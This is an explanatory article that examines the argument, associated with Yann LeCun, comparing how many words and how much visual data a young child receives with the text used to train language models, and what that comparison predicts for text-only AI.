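# Children's language and sensory data as an argument against text-only AI

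## What is the argument from a child's data, and what does it predict?

People who make the argument from a child's data compare what a young child learns from with the text used to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They conclude that a program whose only experience is text will never reach human-level intelligence. The argument's best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company.

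LeCun made the case again at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026. He argued that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone, as The Next Web reported in *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text," he told Gamble in an interview in *AI for the Real World*. In Seoul that October, he made the same point without the arithmetic, saying that language had turned out to be easy for machines but the real world had not, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

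### Language models, tokens and powers of ten

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. After "The cup fell off the table and", a good model gives "broke" a high probability and "sang" a very low one. To write, the program picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. LeCun describes this procedure in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

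Researchers call the pieces tokens. A token can be a word, a punctuation mark or part of a word, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. An untrained model guesses tokens at random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the token that follows. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the correct token more probable. This is called self-supervised learning because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data. In later stages, people rate the model's answers or a computer checks its programs and proofs, as LeCun explains in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*. His comparison with the child concerns pretraining, which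 uses nearly all the text.

A byte is eight binary digits, roughly enough to store one letter. LeCun allows two or three bytes per token, depending on the year of the talk. The totals are so large that people in this debate write them as powers of ten: 10⁶ is a million, 10⁹ a billion, 10¹² a trillion, and 10¹⁴ a hundred trillion. Adding one to the exponent, an increase of one "order of magnitude", multiplies the number by ten. For scale, a million seconds is under twelve days, and a trillion seconds is more than 31,000 years.

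### Two comparisons that point in opposite directions

Writers often switch between two different comparisons without distinguishing them, one in which children learn from less data than AI and one in which they learn from more.

The word comparison measures how much language children and models take in. Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that language models take in three to five orders of magnitude more language than people do. Yet a child who has heard only some tens of millions of words can pick up the rules of a new board game at school. Frank wrote at the time that models trained on no more language than a child receives produced incoherent autocomplete at best. By this measure, models have poor sample efficiency, meaning that they need far more data than a child to reach a given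 level of performance.

The sensory comparison counts all the bytes that come in through a child's eyes, and by this measure the child no longer has less data than the model. In slides for an April 2026 lecture, LeCun (2026) put a large model's training text at 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes and a four-year-old's visual input at 1.1 × 10¹⁴. The argument is then that the model has had too little data, or at least too little of the right kind, and that the problem is its reliance on text.

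Someone who believes that models learn inefficiently should look for a better way of learning from the same text, while someone who believes that text contains too little information should look for other data, such as video. People make both criticisms of the same systems, sometimes together. LeCun did so in a LinkedIn post that D'Cruze (2023) quoted in *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’*. He wrote that animals and humans become smart with "vastly smaller amounts of training data" than AI systems, but he also calculated that a two-year-old has seen about thirty times more data than a language model trains on.

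Those two statements contradict each other if read literally. They are consistent only if "training data" means words in one and bytes in the other, and even that reading is strained, because LeCun's list of fast learners includes crows and octopuses, which have no words to count. The popular figure of 400,000 years of reading adds to the confusion because it makes the training text look immense, while its size in bytes looks comparable to the data from a toddler's first few years. LeCun uses this contrast on purpose. On the podcast, he let the reading time impress the listener before saying that the text is "really not that much data".

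The child's estimated lead in data has also shrunk considerably. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) said that a four-year-old had received fifty times more data than a language model. Two years later the ratio was close to one, because training sets had grown and he had lowered his estimate of how much data the optic nerve carries. His conclusion did not change, which is a reason to suspect that the argument never depended much on the ratio, but on claims about the kind of data the child receives.

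### How the two comparisons fit together

Combining the two comparisons gives a better argument than either alone. The combined argument depends on the order in which children learn things. LeCun's Harvard slides include a chart, credited to the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux, of what infants grasp in their first fourteen months, including that hidden objects still exist, that solid things do not pass through each other, and that unsupported things fall. LeCun told Manyika that infants grasp gravity at around eight to ten months. Babies in high chairs throw toy after toy on the floor and watch each one drop, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't fall.

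All this happens before a child can say much. When children start learning words, they connect them to things they already understand. A toddler who has tipped over a dozen cups needs to hear "spill" only a few times to learn it. This connection between words and what they refer to is called grounding, and Frank lists it among the possible reasons why children need so little language. A text-only model has no experience of spilled cups, so it must work out what spilling is from how the word is used in millions of sentences. The sensory stream would therefore explain the gap in words, because children have already learned most of what they need by seeing and handling things.

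Set out in steps, the joined argument runs as follows.

1. A child hears tens of millions of words in the first five years, while a large language model reads trillions. (Measurement, extrapolated from samples of children's speech environments and from what developers disclose.)
2. By the age of four, a child's eyes have sent the brain about as many bytes as the model's training text contains. (Partly measurement. The waking hours are fairly secure; the rate of the optic nerve is a round estimate.)
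3. Infants grasp a good deal about how objects behave before they can talk. (Measurement, from experiments with infants.)
4. They acquire this grasp from the sensory stream, and it is the reason that few words are enough for them later. (Inference.)
5. No learner can acquire the same grasp from text alone, however much text it reads. (Inference.)
6. Human-level intelligence requires that grasp. (Inference, and partly a matter of how one defines the term.)
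7. Therefore no system that learns from text alone will reach human-level intelligence. (Conclusion, and a prediction.)

The conclusion follows from steps 5 and 6 alone. Steps 1 to 4, which contain the measurements, are evidence for step 5, and someone could accept every measurement and still reject the prediction.

Besides grounding, the explanation in step 4, Frank proposes that evolution equips infants with some knowledge of objects and people, or with brains that acquire it quickly, and that children benefit from conversation in which adults simplify their speech and respond to what the child does. He treats these explanations as compatible. If evolution explains much of children's learning, then sights and sounds explain less of it than the argument requires. Blind children raise a related difficulty, since the calculation in step 2 is about vision. LeCun answers that they get the data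 through touch, as IBM reported in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*.

Most of the disagreement is about step 5. Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, objected to LeCun that people have already compressed what they know about the world into language, so a byte of text may hold far more than a byte of video, and text might contain enough to reconstruct the physical world. LeCun agreed that text is more compressed but argued that this makes it harder to learn from. He said that systems that learn by prediction discover structure through redundancy, the part of a signal that can be predicted from the rest, and video has much more of it than text. If a ball rolls behind a sofa, for example, the frames before and after constrain each other tightly, so a system that predicts them well has to learn something about balls and sofas.

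This is a reasonable account of why learning physics from text should be hard, but it does not show that doing so is impossible. A learner might make up for text's low redundancy by reading much more, as language models do. When LeCun was asked in 2024 whether one could build a deep model of the world by predicting words, he answered "most probably no", which was more careful than some of his later remarks.

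On step 6, LeCun sides with those who think intelligence needs grounding in some reality, though he accepts that a simulated one would be enough. He often points to cats and dogs, which plan complicated actions without language. Their example supports the view that understanding the physical world does not require language, but it doesn't show whether every kind of human-level thinking requires an understanding of the physical world.

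### What the argument predicts

LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day match humans in every domain. But he predicts that training on text alone will never get them there, at any scale.

Taken strictly, the forecast applies only to text-only models. It therefore no longer covered some leading systems when D'Cruze reported on it in December 2023, the month Google introduced Gemini as a multimodal model built to handle video and audio as well as text. LeCun usually also includes models that convert images into tokens and mix them with text, and on the podcast he called such additions "hacks". The child's data cannot support this broader forecast by itself, because a model that trains on enough video is no longer short of sensory data. LeCun needs a separate argument about how models learn from video.

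He also makes exceptions for coding and mathematics. In the interview with Gamble, he accepted that language models work well in both, saying that reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. His Harvard slides, two years earlier, had listed maths among the things such models were not good for. He does not expect them to achieve common sense or planning in everyday life. His usual evidence is that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about twenty hours and a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table, while no company sells a car that drives itself everywhere or a robot that does the housework.

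Those examples test several abilities together. A machine might fail to load a dishwasher because it doesn't understand plates, or because it can't see or grip them well. Fridman asked whether a language model could have the concepts needed for driving and only lack the ability to process what a camera sees, and LeCun's short answer was no.

### Who makes which comparison

LeCun relies mainly on the sensory comparison, and he has a financial interest in it. He is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which had raised over $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University (2026). In a lecture at Brown that month, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". AMI builds what he calls world models, systems that predict how a situation will change, including as a result of their own actions.

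LeCun argues separately that predicting the next token is feasible because the list of tokens is finite, whereas nobody can list all possible next frames of a video. Much of what happens in those frames is also unpredictable. A dropped bottle will certainly fall, but no one can say where each droplet will land. A system that tries to predict every pixel produces a blurry average. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts the scene into an abstract summary that leaves out the unpredictable detail, then predicts the next summary. On 29 October 2026, he and Randall Balestriero posted a study reporting that a small model well supplied with data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. The study is the subject of Cadot (2026), *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*.

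LeCun has a stake in a rival approach, so his summaries of what language models cannot do come from a competitor. That does not make the argument wrong, and he held the view well before the company existed. He had been trying to get machines to learn from video for more than a decade, and he was making the comparison with the child in 2023, while he still worked at Meta.

Developmental psychologists mostly compare how many words children and language models receive, and they treat the gap as a puzzle about children. Frank asks what explains the gap, and he warns that some of it may come from giving models hard reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help. He does not predict a ceiling for language models. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics takes a similar approach. According to the institute's *Brains over Bots* (2025), a person who learned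 language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Rowland and her colleagues attribute the child's advantage to the way children learn. Children crawl towards things, point at them and put them in their mouths, and so keep creating new occasions for learning. The researchers do not think the amount of information is the key. Although Rowland and LeCun agree that the senses matter, this view is hard to reconcile with an argument that begins by counting bytes.

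Some researchers reach a conclusion close to LeCun's without comparing amounts of data. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, for example, has argued that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius, and that AI systems need to run embodied simulations in virtual environments to build physical intuition, as 凤凰网 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

Commentators on AI progress tend to use the word comparison to answer predictions that AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. One example is *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site. Its author, who has a four-month-old child, reasons that a general intelligence would learn more like the child does. This claim is about what should count as general intelligence, and it leaves open how capable an inefficient learner could become. To be generous to the other side, the author assumes that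 a child hears 100 words a minute, twelve hours a day, for four years. That comes to about 105 million words, which the author considers absurdly high for a real child.

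## How many words does a child hear, and how many does a language model read?

No one has recorded every word a child hears in the first five years, so researchers record some hours, count the words, and scale the count up to a week, a year or a childhood. Estimates of a five-year-old's word budget, the total number of words a learner has met so far, run from about 6 million to about 60 million. They vary with which hours researchers choose, whose speech they count and how long they assume the child is awake. A language model's training text is easier to count because the developer's software has already split it into tokens, but many companies keep the total secret.

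### Counting words by hand

The most famous estimate comes from two American child development researchers, Hart and Risley (2003), who followed 42 families in Kansas City. *The Early Catastrophe*, an extract from their 1995 book, describes how they recorded each family at home for an hour a month, from when the child was seven to nine months old until age three, then transcribed the tapes and counted the words.

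On average, a child in a professional family heard 2,153 words an hour, a child in a working-class family 1,251, and a child in a family on welfare 616. To estimate longer totals, Hart and Risley assumed that a child is awake for 14 hours a day, which they rounded to 100 hours a week, or 5,200 a year. For the professional families, 2,153 × 5,200 gives 11.2 million words a year, or almost 45 million in four years. The same calculation gives four-year totals of 26 million for working-class families and 13 million for families on welfare.

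The difference between the highest and lowest totals became famous as the "30-million-word gap". The article's subtitle puts the gap at age three, but the calculated difference is about 24 million words at that age and reaches 30 million only shortly before the fourth birthday.

Such a large number also rests on only 19 children, 13 in the professional group and six in the welfare group. *Language input to infants of different socioeconomic statuses* (Dailey and Bergelson, 2021) points out that all six welfare families were Black, while only one of the professional families was. The comparison therefore mixes income with other differences between communities. The count covers only what one parent said to the child, and parents may talk more when a researcher is in the room. The visits were also usually in the early evening, when families talk more than at other times of day.

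Hart and Risley offered their totals as a first approximation. They argued that any error was smaller than a factor of ten, so if they estimated 60,000 words a week, the true figure could not be 6,000 or 600,000. That estimate is precise enough for a comparison with a language model, though the margin is wide for education policy.

### Recorders that children wear

Many researchers now use a small recorder that fits into a pocket on the child's chest and runs all day, with no observer present. The software of one widely used system, LENA, sorts the sound into adult speech, the child's own voice, other children, television, noise and silence. It then estimates the number of adult words from the pattern of consonants and vowels, without recognising the words themselves. Compared with human transcripts of 70 hours of recordings, its average count was 2 percent too low.

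Between 2006 and 2009, 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area used this system to make more than 3,200 usable twelve-hour recordings of children aged two months to four years. An average day contained about 12,700 adult words spoken near the child, or 4.6 million a year and 23 million by age five. Class differences were much smaller than in Kansas City. By age four, the children of the most educated mothers had heard about four million more words than the children of the least educated. A gap of 30 million appeared only between the most talkative 2 percent of families and the least talkative 2 percent.

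*BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) relies on the Denver recordings for its claim that a learner of English hears fewer than 100 million words between infancy and maturity. The Denver rate gives 93 million words by age twenty, assuming that teenagers hear as much adult speech as toddlers do. The sample stops at age four, so it can't be used to check that assumption.

Deb Roy of the MIT Media Lab avoided much of this extrapolation by recording a single child almost continuously. He fitted his home with cameras and microphones that recorded over 200,000 hours of audio and video between his son's birth and third birthday. The total exceeds the roughly 26,000 hours in three years because many devices ran at once. According to *The Birth of a Word*, the transcribed part covers the ages of 9 to 24 months and contains more than 8 million words, or over half a million a month.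 That figure includes the child's own words and conversations between adults. Although this is only one home, its monthly total is not far from the Denver average of about 390,000.

Transcription remains the bottleneck because all-day recordings accumulate faster than people can type them out, and speech-recognition software struggles with noisy households. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen, 2026) proposes a partial remedy, a system that selects the utterances such software can transcribe reliably, so that it doesn't have to transcribe the whole day. Shorter recordings would be less work, but they can mislead. Dailey and Bergelson cite a 2019 comparison, led by Elika Bergelson, in which short home videos and long audio recordings gave different pictures of what babies hear, and the videos may exaggerate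 how much they hear.

### Speech to the child and speech around the child

The word-gap dispute was about which words to count. Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2019), in *Reexamining the Verbal Environments of Children From Different Socioeconomic Backgrounds*, tested the 30-million figure using home observations of 42 children in five American communities. They made three counts. The first included only what the main caregivers said to the child, the second added what the rest of the family said to the child, and the third included all talk within the child's hearing.

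Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2018) report in *Language Does Matter*, a reply to their critics, that caregivers in low-income Black families in the Black Belt, a region of the American South, addressed 1,838 words an hour to the child. That is three times the rate in Kansas City's welfare families and close to the rate in professional families there. When the researchers counted all the talk within earshot, the gap between rich and poor disappeared.

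In *Language Matters*, Golinkoff, Hoff and colleagues objected that the new study could not show that the gap was absent, because it had no group as highly educated as the professional families in Kansas City. They also argued that overheard speech does little for a child who is only starting to talk. To learn from it, a toddler must stop playing, follow other people's conversation and guess what they are talking about. Speech addressed to the child can be easier to learn from, as when a toddler in a high chair hears "Juice. You like your juice?" with the juice in front of them.

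Dailey and Bergelson then pooled 19 studies covering nearly 2,000 children. On average, children from poorer homes heard about 0.4 standard deviations less speech, a much smaller gap than Hart and Risley's figures imply. Much of the original dispute was about which speech to count, since studies that counted only child-directed speech (what people say to the child) found a large difference between income groups, while studies that counted all speech found none.

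It isn't obvious which definition suits a comparison with AI. Nobody addresses a language model during pretraining, so in that respect its text resembles overheard speech. But if young children learn mainly from what people say to them, as Golinkoff and colleagues believe, then the number of words useful to them is smaller than the recorders' count, and their advantage over language models in sample efficiency is larger.

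Sperry and colleagues also pointed out that long one-to-one conversations with toddlers are typical of well-off American homes but unusual among the world's cultures. In *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, Dupoux (2016) writes that the amount of speech infants receive can vary more than tenfold, citing his own work with Alejandrina Cristia and others, along with studies of a Mayan village and of low-income American families.

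Children's progress varies much less than the number of words they hear. They all begin babbling between six and ten months. If the start of babbling depended directly on the number of words heard, Dupoux notes, a tenfold difference would mean that some children babbled at six months and others at five years. Children also say their first words, and first combine words, within a fairly narrow range of ages. Their vocabulary and the complexity of their sentences do depend on how much speech they hear, but a small amount seems to be enough to get them talking. A child who hears very few words is therefore a fair choice for the comparison with AI.

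### From monthly rates to a word budget

Frank used such estimates to set rough bounds on a child's language input. His low estimate was about 100,000 words a month, drawing on Bergelson's 2019 comparison of North American recordings, and his high estimate was about 1 million, drawing on Roy's recordings and Dupoux's review. Over sixty months, that gives between 6 million and 60 million words by the fifth birthday. The Denver average and all three Kansas City groups fall within this range.

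Frank added reading to the estimate for older learners. A twenty-year-old who has heard a million words a month has heard somewhat over 200 million words. Someone who reads two or three books a week, each about 100,000 words long, adds at least 10 million words a year. Reading at that rate for 10 to 15 years brings the upper bound to roughly 400 million words, although a constant reader could exceed it. A twenty-year-old who heard and read little might have encountered only about 30 million.

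### How much text language models read

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had a training set of 500 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on more than a trillion in 2022, and a leaked figure for one company's model the following year was 3.6 trillion, as Frank reported. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 in 2024, thirty times GPT-3's total. In 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models, among the largest totals disclosed by any developer. LeCun's April 2026 estimate of 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes is equivalent to 30 trillion tokens, assuming three bytes per token.

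Researchers who study small models give similar figures, counted in words. Jumelet and colleagues put current models at more than 10 trillion words, and *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives a common range of 10¹² to 10¹³. The developers of the strongest commercial models mostly don't disclose their totals, so the largest training set may be bigger than any of these.

Transcripts of what children hear are scarce by comparison. CHILDES, the main public archive of conversations with children, contains only about 29 million words of English, according to Feng and colleagues. An average Denver child would hear that many in a little over six years. Their own study used recordings from cameras worn by children in 20 English-speaking families, and the transcripts totaled 2.8 million tokens. Each family supplied between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens. Researchers therefore cannot yet train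 a model on everything one child heard while learning to talk.

### Working out the ratio

Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11.25 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. That is about 490,000 times the 23 million words the average Denver child has heard by age five.

The table repeats the calculation for other learners and models, using the full size of each training set.

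| Learner | Words so far | GPT-3 (2020) | Llama 3.1 (2024) | Qwen3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, lower bound | 6 million | 63,000 | 1.9 million | 4.5 million |
| Five-year-old, Denver average | 23 million | 16,000 | 490,000 | 1.2 million |
| Five-year-old, upper bound | 60 million | 6,300 | 190,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy reader aged twenty | 400 million | 940 | 28,000 | 68,000 |

The ratio of words a model reads to words a person takes in depends most on the choice of model, since Qwen3's training set is 72 times the size of GPT-3's. Moving between the lower and upper bounds for a five-year-old changes the ratio by a factor of ten. Using a well-read adult instead of a five-year-old from a talkative home lowers it by a factor of nearly seven. Frank's gap of three to five powers of ten was right for the models he compared in 2023, but the gap now exceeds six powers of ten for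 newer models and a child who hears little speech.

Converting tokens to words matters less, because treating every token as a word would raise each ratio by only a third. The conversion is also rough for these models, since their training text includes computer code and many languages besides English. Even if just a tenth of Llama 3.1's tokens were English prose, the model would have read about 49,000 words for each word the Denver child had heard.

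Popular versions of the ratio go out of date quickly. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics quoted 92,000 years of learning for ChatGPT. At the Denver rate, that is about 420 billion words, which fits a model of GPT-3's size. The same calculation gives 2.4 million years for Llama 3.1.

### What word counts leave out

Spoken and printed words give a learner different information, which a word count ignores. A transcript of a parent talking at breakfast omits the tone of voice, the pauses, the gestures and the objects the parent points at. Golinkoff and colleagues list intonation, simpler grammar, gesture and touch among the features that distinguish speech to small children from speech between adults. They also report that in one group of low-income families, the fluency and connectedness of a mother's exchanges with her two-year-old predicted the child's language a year later far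 better than the number of words she used. Twenty-three million words heard at home may therefore teach a child more than the same number in print would. Researchers disagree about how much of children's efficiency comes from conversation, the senses or evolution.

LENA leaves out television and other children's speech, so its totals are lower than the number of words a child hears. Omitting television may matter little, since there is evidence, cited by Golinkoff and colleagues, that very young children do not learn language from a screen unless the person on it responds to them, as in a video call. Once children can read, they also get language from text. Jumelet and colleagues note that children's books and similar material have longer, more complex sentences and a much more varied vocabulary than everyday speech to children, so a thousand words from a book are not equivalent to a thousand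 words of conversation.

Repetition complicates the word counts for both children and models. A child may hear "put your shoes on" several thousand times, and each time adds four words to the count. For models, a total can mean either the size of the text collection or the amount of text processed in training. OpenAI collected about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3 but processed only 300 billion during training. It went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of its main collection of web pages. The distinction matters more for small models, which are often trained on the same text many times. A model that reads 100 million words ten times has processed a billion words, though its collection is only about as large as what a child hears. The BabyLM competition's data limits have to account for this difference.

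### What holds for any choice of figures

GPT-3, a small model by current standards, processed about 560 times as many words in training as a heavy reader encounters by the age of twenty. Llama 3.1 processed 28,000 times as many. Resolving the word-gap dispute could not change these ratios much, because children in Hart and Risley's professional families heard only 3.5 times as many words as children in their welfare families. A higher estimate of how much people talk would not close the gap either. If a child heard 105 million words by the age of four, the Wellesley author's deliberately inflated total, Llama 3.1 would still have processed over 100,000 times as many.

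The exact ratio is much less certain, and it is easy to misread as a measure of how much text a model needs. Developers choose the size of a training set to make the model as capable as they can afford across law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages, not to find the smallest amount of text from which a machine could learn to talk. GPT-3 already wrote fluent English after training on a small fraction of the text that Meta later used for Llama 3.1, so the extra text was not needed for fluency. To find out how little text is enough, researchers have to train models on much smaller collections and test what they learn.

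## How much data reaches a child's brain through the senses?

LeCun estimates how much visual data a child has received by multiplying the seconds the child has spent awake, the number of nerve fibres that run from the eyes to the brain, and the bytes each fibre carries per second. The product of the last two is the sensory bandwidth of vision, the rate at which data travels from the eyes to the brain. This rate is the weakest part of the estimate. LeCun cut it to a tenth of its original value between 2024 and 2026, and neuroscientists who measure other stages of seeing and acting get rates that differ by up to a factor of a hundred million.

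### The calculation in 2024

LeCun put all his inputs on one slide of his Harvard lecture in March 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds. Each optic nerve, the cable from an eye to the brain, has about a million fibres, which makes two million for both eyes. LeCun assumed that each fibre carries about 10 bytes per second:

5.76 × 10⁷ seconds × 2 × 10⁶ fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

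For the language model, he took ten trillion tokens at two bytes each:

10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

The child's total is 58 times the model's, which LeCun rounded to 50. At 20 million bytes per second, a child would pass the model's total after about 280 waking hours, less than a month of life. He also noted that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube about every half hour, so a developer could easily find as much video as a child sees.

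The estimate changes little with the number of waking hours assumed. LeCun's figure implies eleven hours a day, while Hart and Risley assumed fourteen in their word counts. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* recalculates the total using sixteen hours a day and gets 1.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes, which is the same order of magnitude as LeCun's figure.

The calculation covers only sight. LeCun told Fridman that touch has a similar bandwidth and hearing a little less, so including both would nearly triple the total. He gave no measurements for either.

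### What changed by 2026

By 2026, LeCun was using a rate of one byte per second for each fibre, as he told Gamble. He had also raised his figure for the model's training data to between 20 and 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each.

| Input | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 | none |
| Optic nerve fibres, both eyes | 2 million | 2 million | none |
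| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 | divided by 10 |
| **Child's visual data, in bytes** | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | divided by 10 |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 20 to 30 trillion | multiplied by 2 to 3 |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 | multiplied by 1.5 |
| **Model's text, in bytes** | 2 × 10¹³ | 6 to 9 × 10¹³ | multiplied by 3 to 4.5 |
| **Child's data divided by model's** | 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 | divided by 30 to 45 |

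Most of the fall in the ratio comes from LeCun's lower estimate of the optic nerve's data rate. If he had kept his original rate and changed only the text figures, the child would still have received 13 to 19 times as much data as the model. The number of tokens grew because developers trained models on more text, but the extra byte per token doesn't represent more text. Two bytes can number only 65,536 different tokens, and many newer models have larger vocabularies, so their tokens need a third byte.

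LeCun kept his conclusion as the ratio of the child's data to the models' training data fell. Alibaba's Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, which at three bytes per token come to 1.08 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 94 percent of the child's total. LeCun presumably does not think that Qwen3 understands the physical world nearly as well as a four-year-old does.

Copies of the calculation often contain mistakes. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) lists the steps from 2024 but confuses the units, multiplying the ten trillion tokens by 0.75 words per token and then by two bytes per token. It rounds the result to 10¹³ bytes, which is a hundredth of the child's 10¹⁵, but still gives the ratio as 50. In November 2026, 凤凰网 reported that a person would need several thousand years to read the model's text, about a hundredth of LeCun's figure of 400,000 years. The same article called the text negligible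 compared with what a child sees, although it put both at about 100 terabytes, or 10¹⁴ bytes.

LeCun's own figures have also been imprecise. While he was still at Meta, he said the optic nerve carries "about one megabyte per second, give or take", according to *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, and calculated a total of 10¹⁴ bytes. One megabyte per second gives only 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes. He may have meant one megabyte per second for each eye, which would match what he told Gamble.

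### What the eye sends to the brain

Much of the processing of an image happens inside the eye. In the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, cells called cones turn light into electrical signals. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the six million cones of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. Circuits in the retina combine these signals and pass the result to about a million ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Ganglion cells signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. The spikes are all much alike, so their timing carries the information.

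Researchers count the bits in a series of spikes using a measure that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and an event with one chance in a thousand carries about ten. The average over all possible events, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), is called the entropy. It is high when a signal is hard to predict and zero when the next event is certain.

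Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, applied this measure to guinea pig retinas. They recorded the spikes of ganglion cells while showing the retina films of natural scenes. The films imitated the motion an eye normally encounters, such as its own jumps and tremors, the animal's movement through its surroundings, and passing objects. Each film lasted 20 to 27 seconds, and they repeated it 60 to 100 times.

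The researchers divided the recordings into 5-millisecond intervals and noted whether the cell fired in each one. They calculated the cell's total entropy from the variety of its firing patterns during a film. Part of that variety was noise, which they measured by comparing the cell's responses to repeated showings of the same film. Subtracting the noise from the total left the information the cell carried about the film.

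Each cell sent an average of 6 to 13 bits per second, or roughly one byte, depending on its type. Koch and colleagues then multiplied each type's rate by the number of such cells in the eye. For example, about 6,000 cells of the fastest type sent 13 bits per second each, or 78,000 in all. The total for the guinea pig's roughly 100,000 fibres was about 875,000 bits per second. A human optic nerve has about ten times as many fibres, so Koch and colleagues concluded that a human eye would send around 10 million bits per second, roughly the rate of an Ethernet connection.

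Multiplying the guinea pig total by exactly ten gives 8.75 million bits per second for one human eye and 17.5 million for two, or 2.2 megabytes per second. LeCun's 2026 rate of two megabytes per second is close to this, and his 2024 rate was about nine times too high. *Highlights* also points out the discrepancy in the 2024 rate, using the figure of 8.75 million bits from a question-and-answer site.

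The 2024 rate is closer to the maximum an optic nerve could carry. Zheng and Meister put this maximum at 100 million bits per second, assuming that very strong stimulation makes a million fibres each fire 50 times a second, at two bits per spike. LeCun's 10 bytes per fibre comes to 80 million bits per second. But the guinea pig cells averaged only three to eight spikes a second during films of natural scenes.

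Koch and colleagues extrapolated their human figure from guinea pigs, and they had no recordings by type for about 30 percent of the guinea pig's fibres. They assigned those fibres the average rate of 18 cells that they had recorded but could not classify. They also treated every cell as an independent channel. Neighbouring ganglion cells respond to overlapping patches of the scene, so their signals partly duplicate each other, and a person's two eyes see mostly the same things. The amount of distinct information is therefore lower than the sum across cells, though Koch and colleagues did not calculate by how much.

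Rates per cell also vary between experiments. The review *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists averages of 21 and 13 bits per second for two groups of guinea pig cells, but only two to three for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots. At 2 to 21 bits per second each, two million human fibres would carry between 3 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁴ bytes by age four. LeCun's current figure falls within this range, but his earlier one is well outside it.

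On the podcast, LeCun described his total as the information that had reached the child's visual cortex, the part of the brain that first analyses images in detail. The optic nerve doesn't lead there directly, and much less information may arrive than leaves the eye. *The restless brain*, an article on the brain's internal activity, estimates that the optic nerve carries a million bits per second, about a tenth of Koch and colleagues' figure, and that only 10,000 bits per second reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signals. At that rate, a four-year-old's visual cortex would have received 72 gigabytes, about 1/1,600 of LeCun's 2026 total.

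### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister measured how much information people use when they act. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about ten bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which they can't predict.

Finger speed does not seem to be the bottleneck, because people also take in information slowly in tasks that require no fast typing. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In one record-setting solve, the competitor inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to just under 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack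 of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised binary digits for five minutes took in about five.

Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* explains that Zheng and Meister collected results from existing studies rather than doing new experiments. Their figure of ten bits per second is an order of magnitude, and the rate varies by task. Their list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with the billion or so that the sense organs take in.

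The rate depends on which actions the researcher counts as different. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, describes the rate as how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the typed text, while pressing the same key slightly harder does not.

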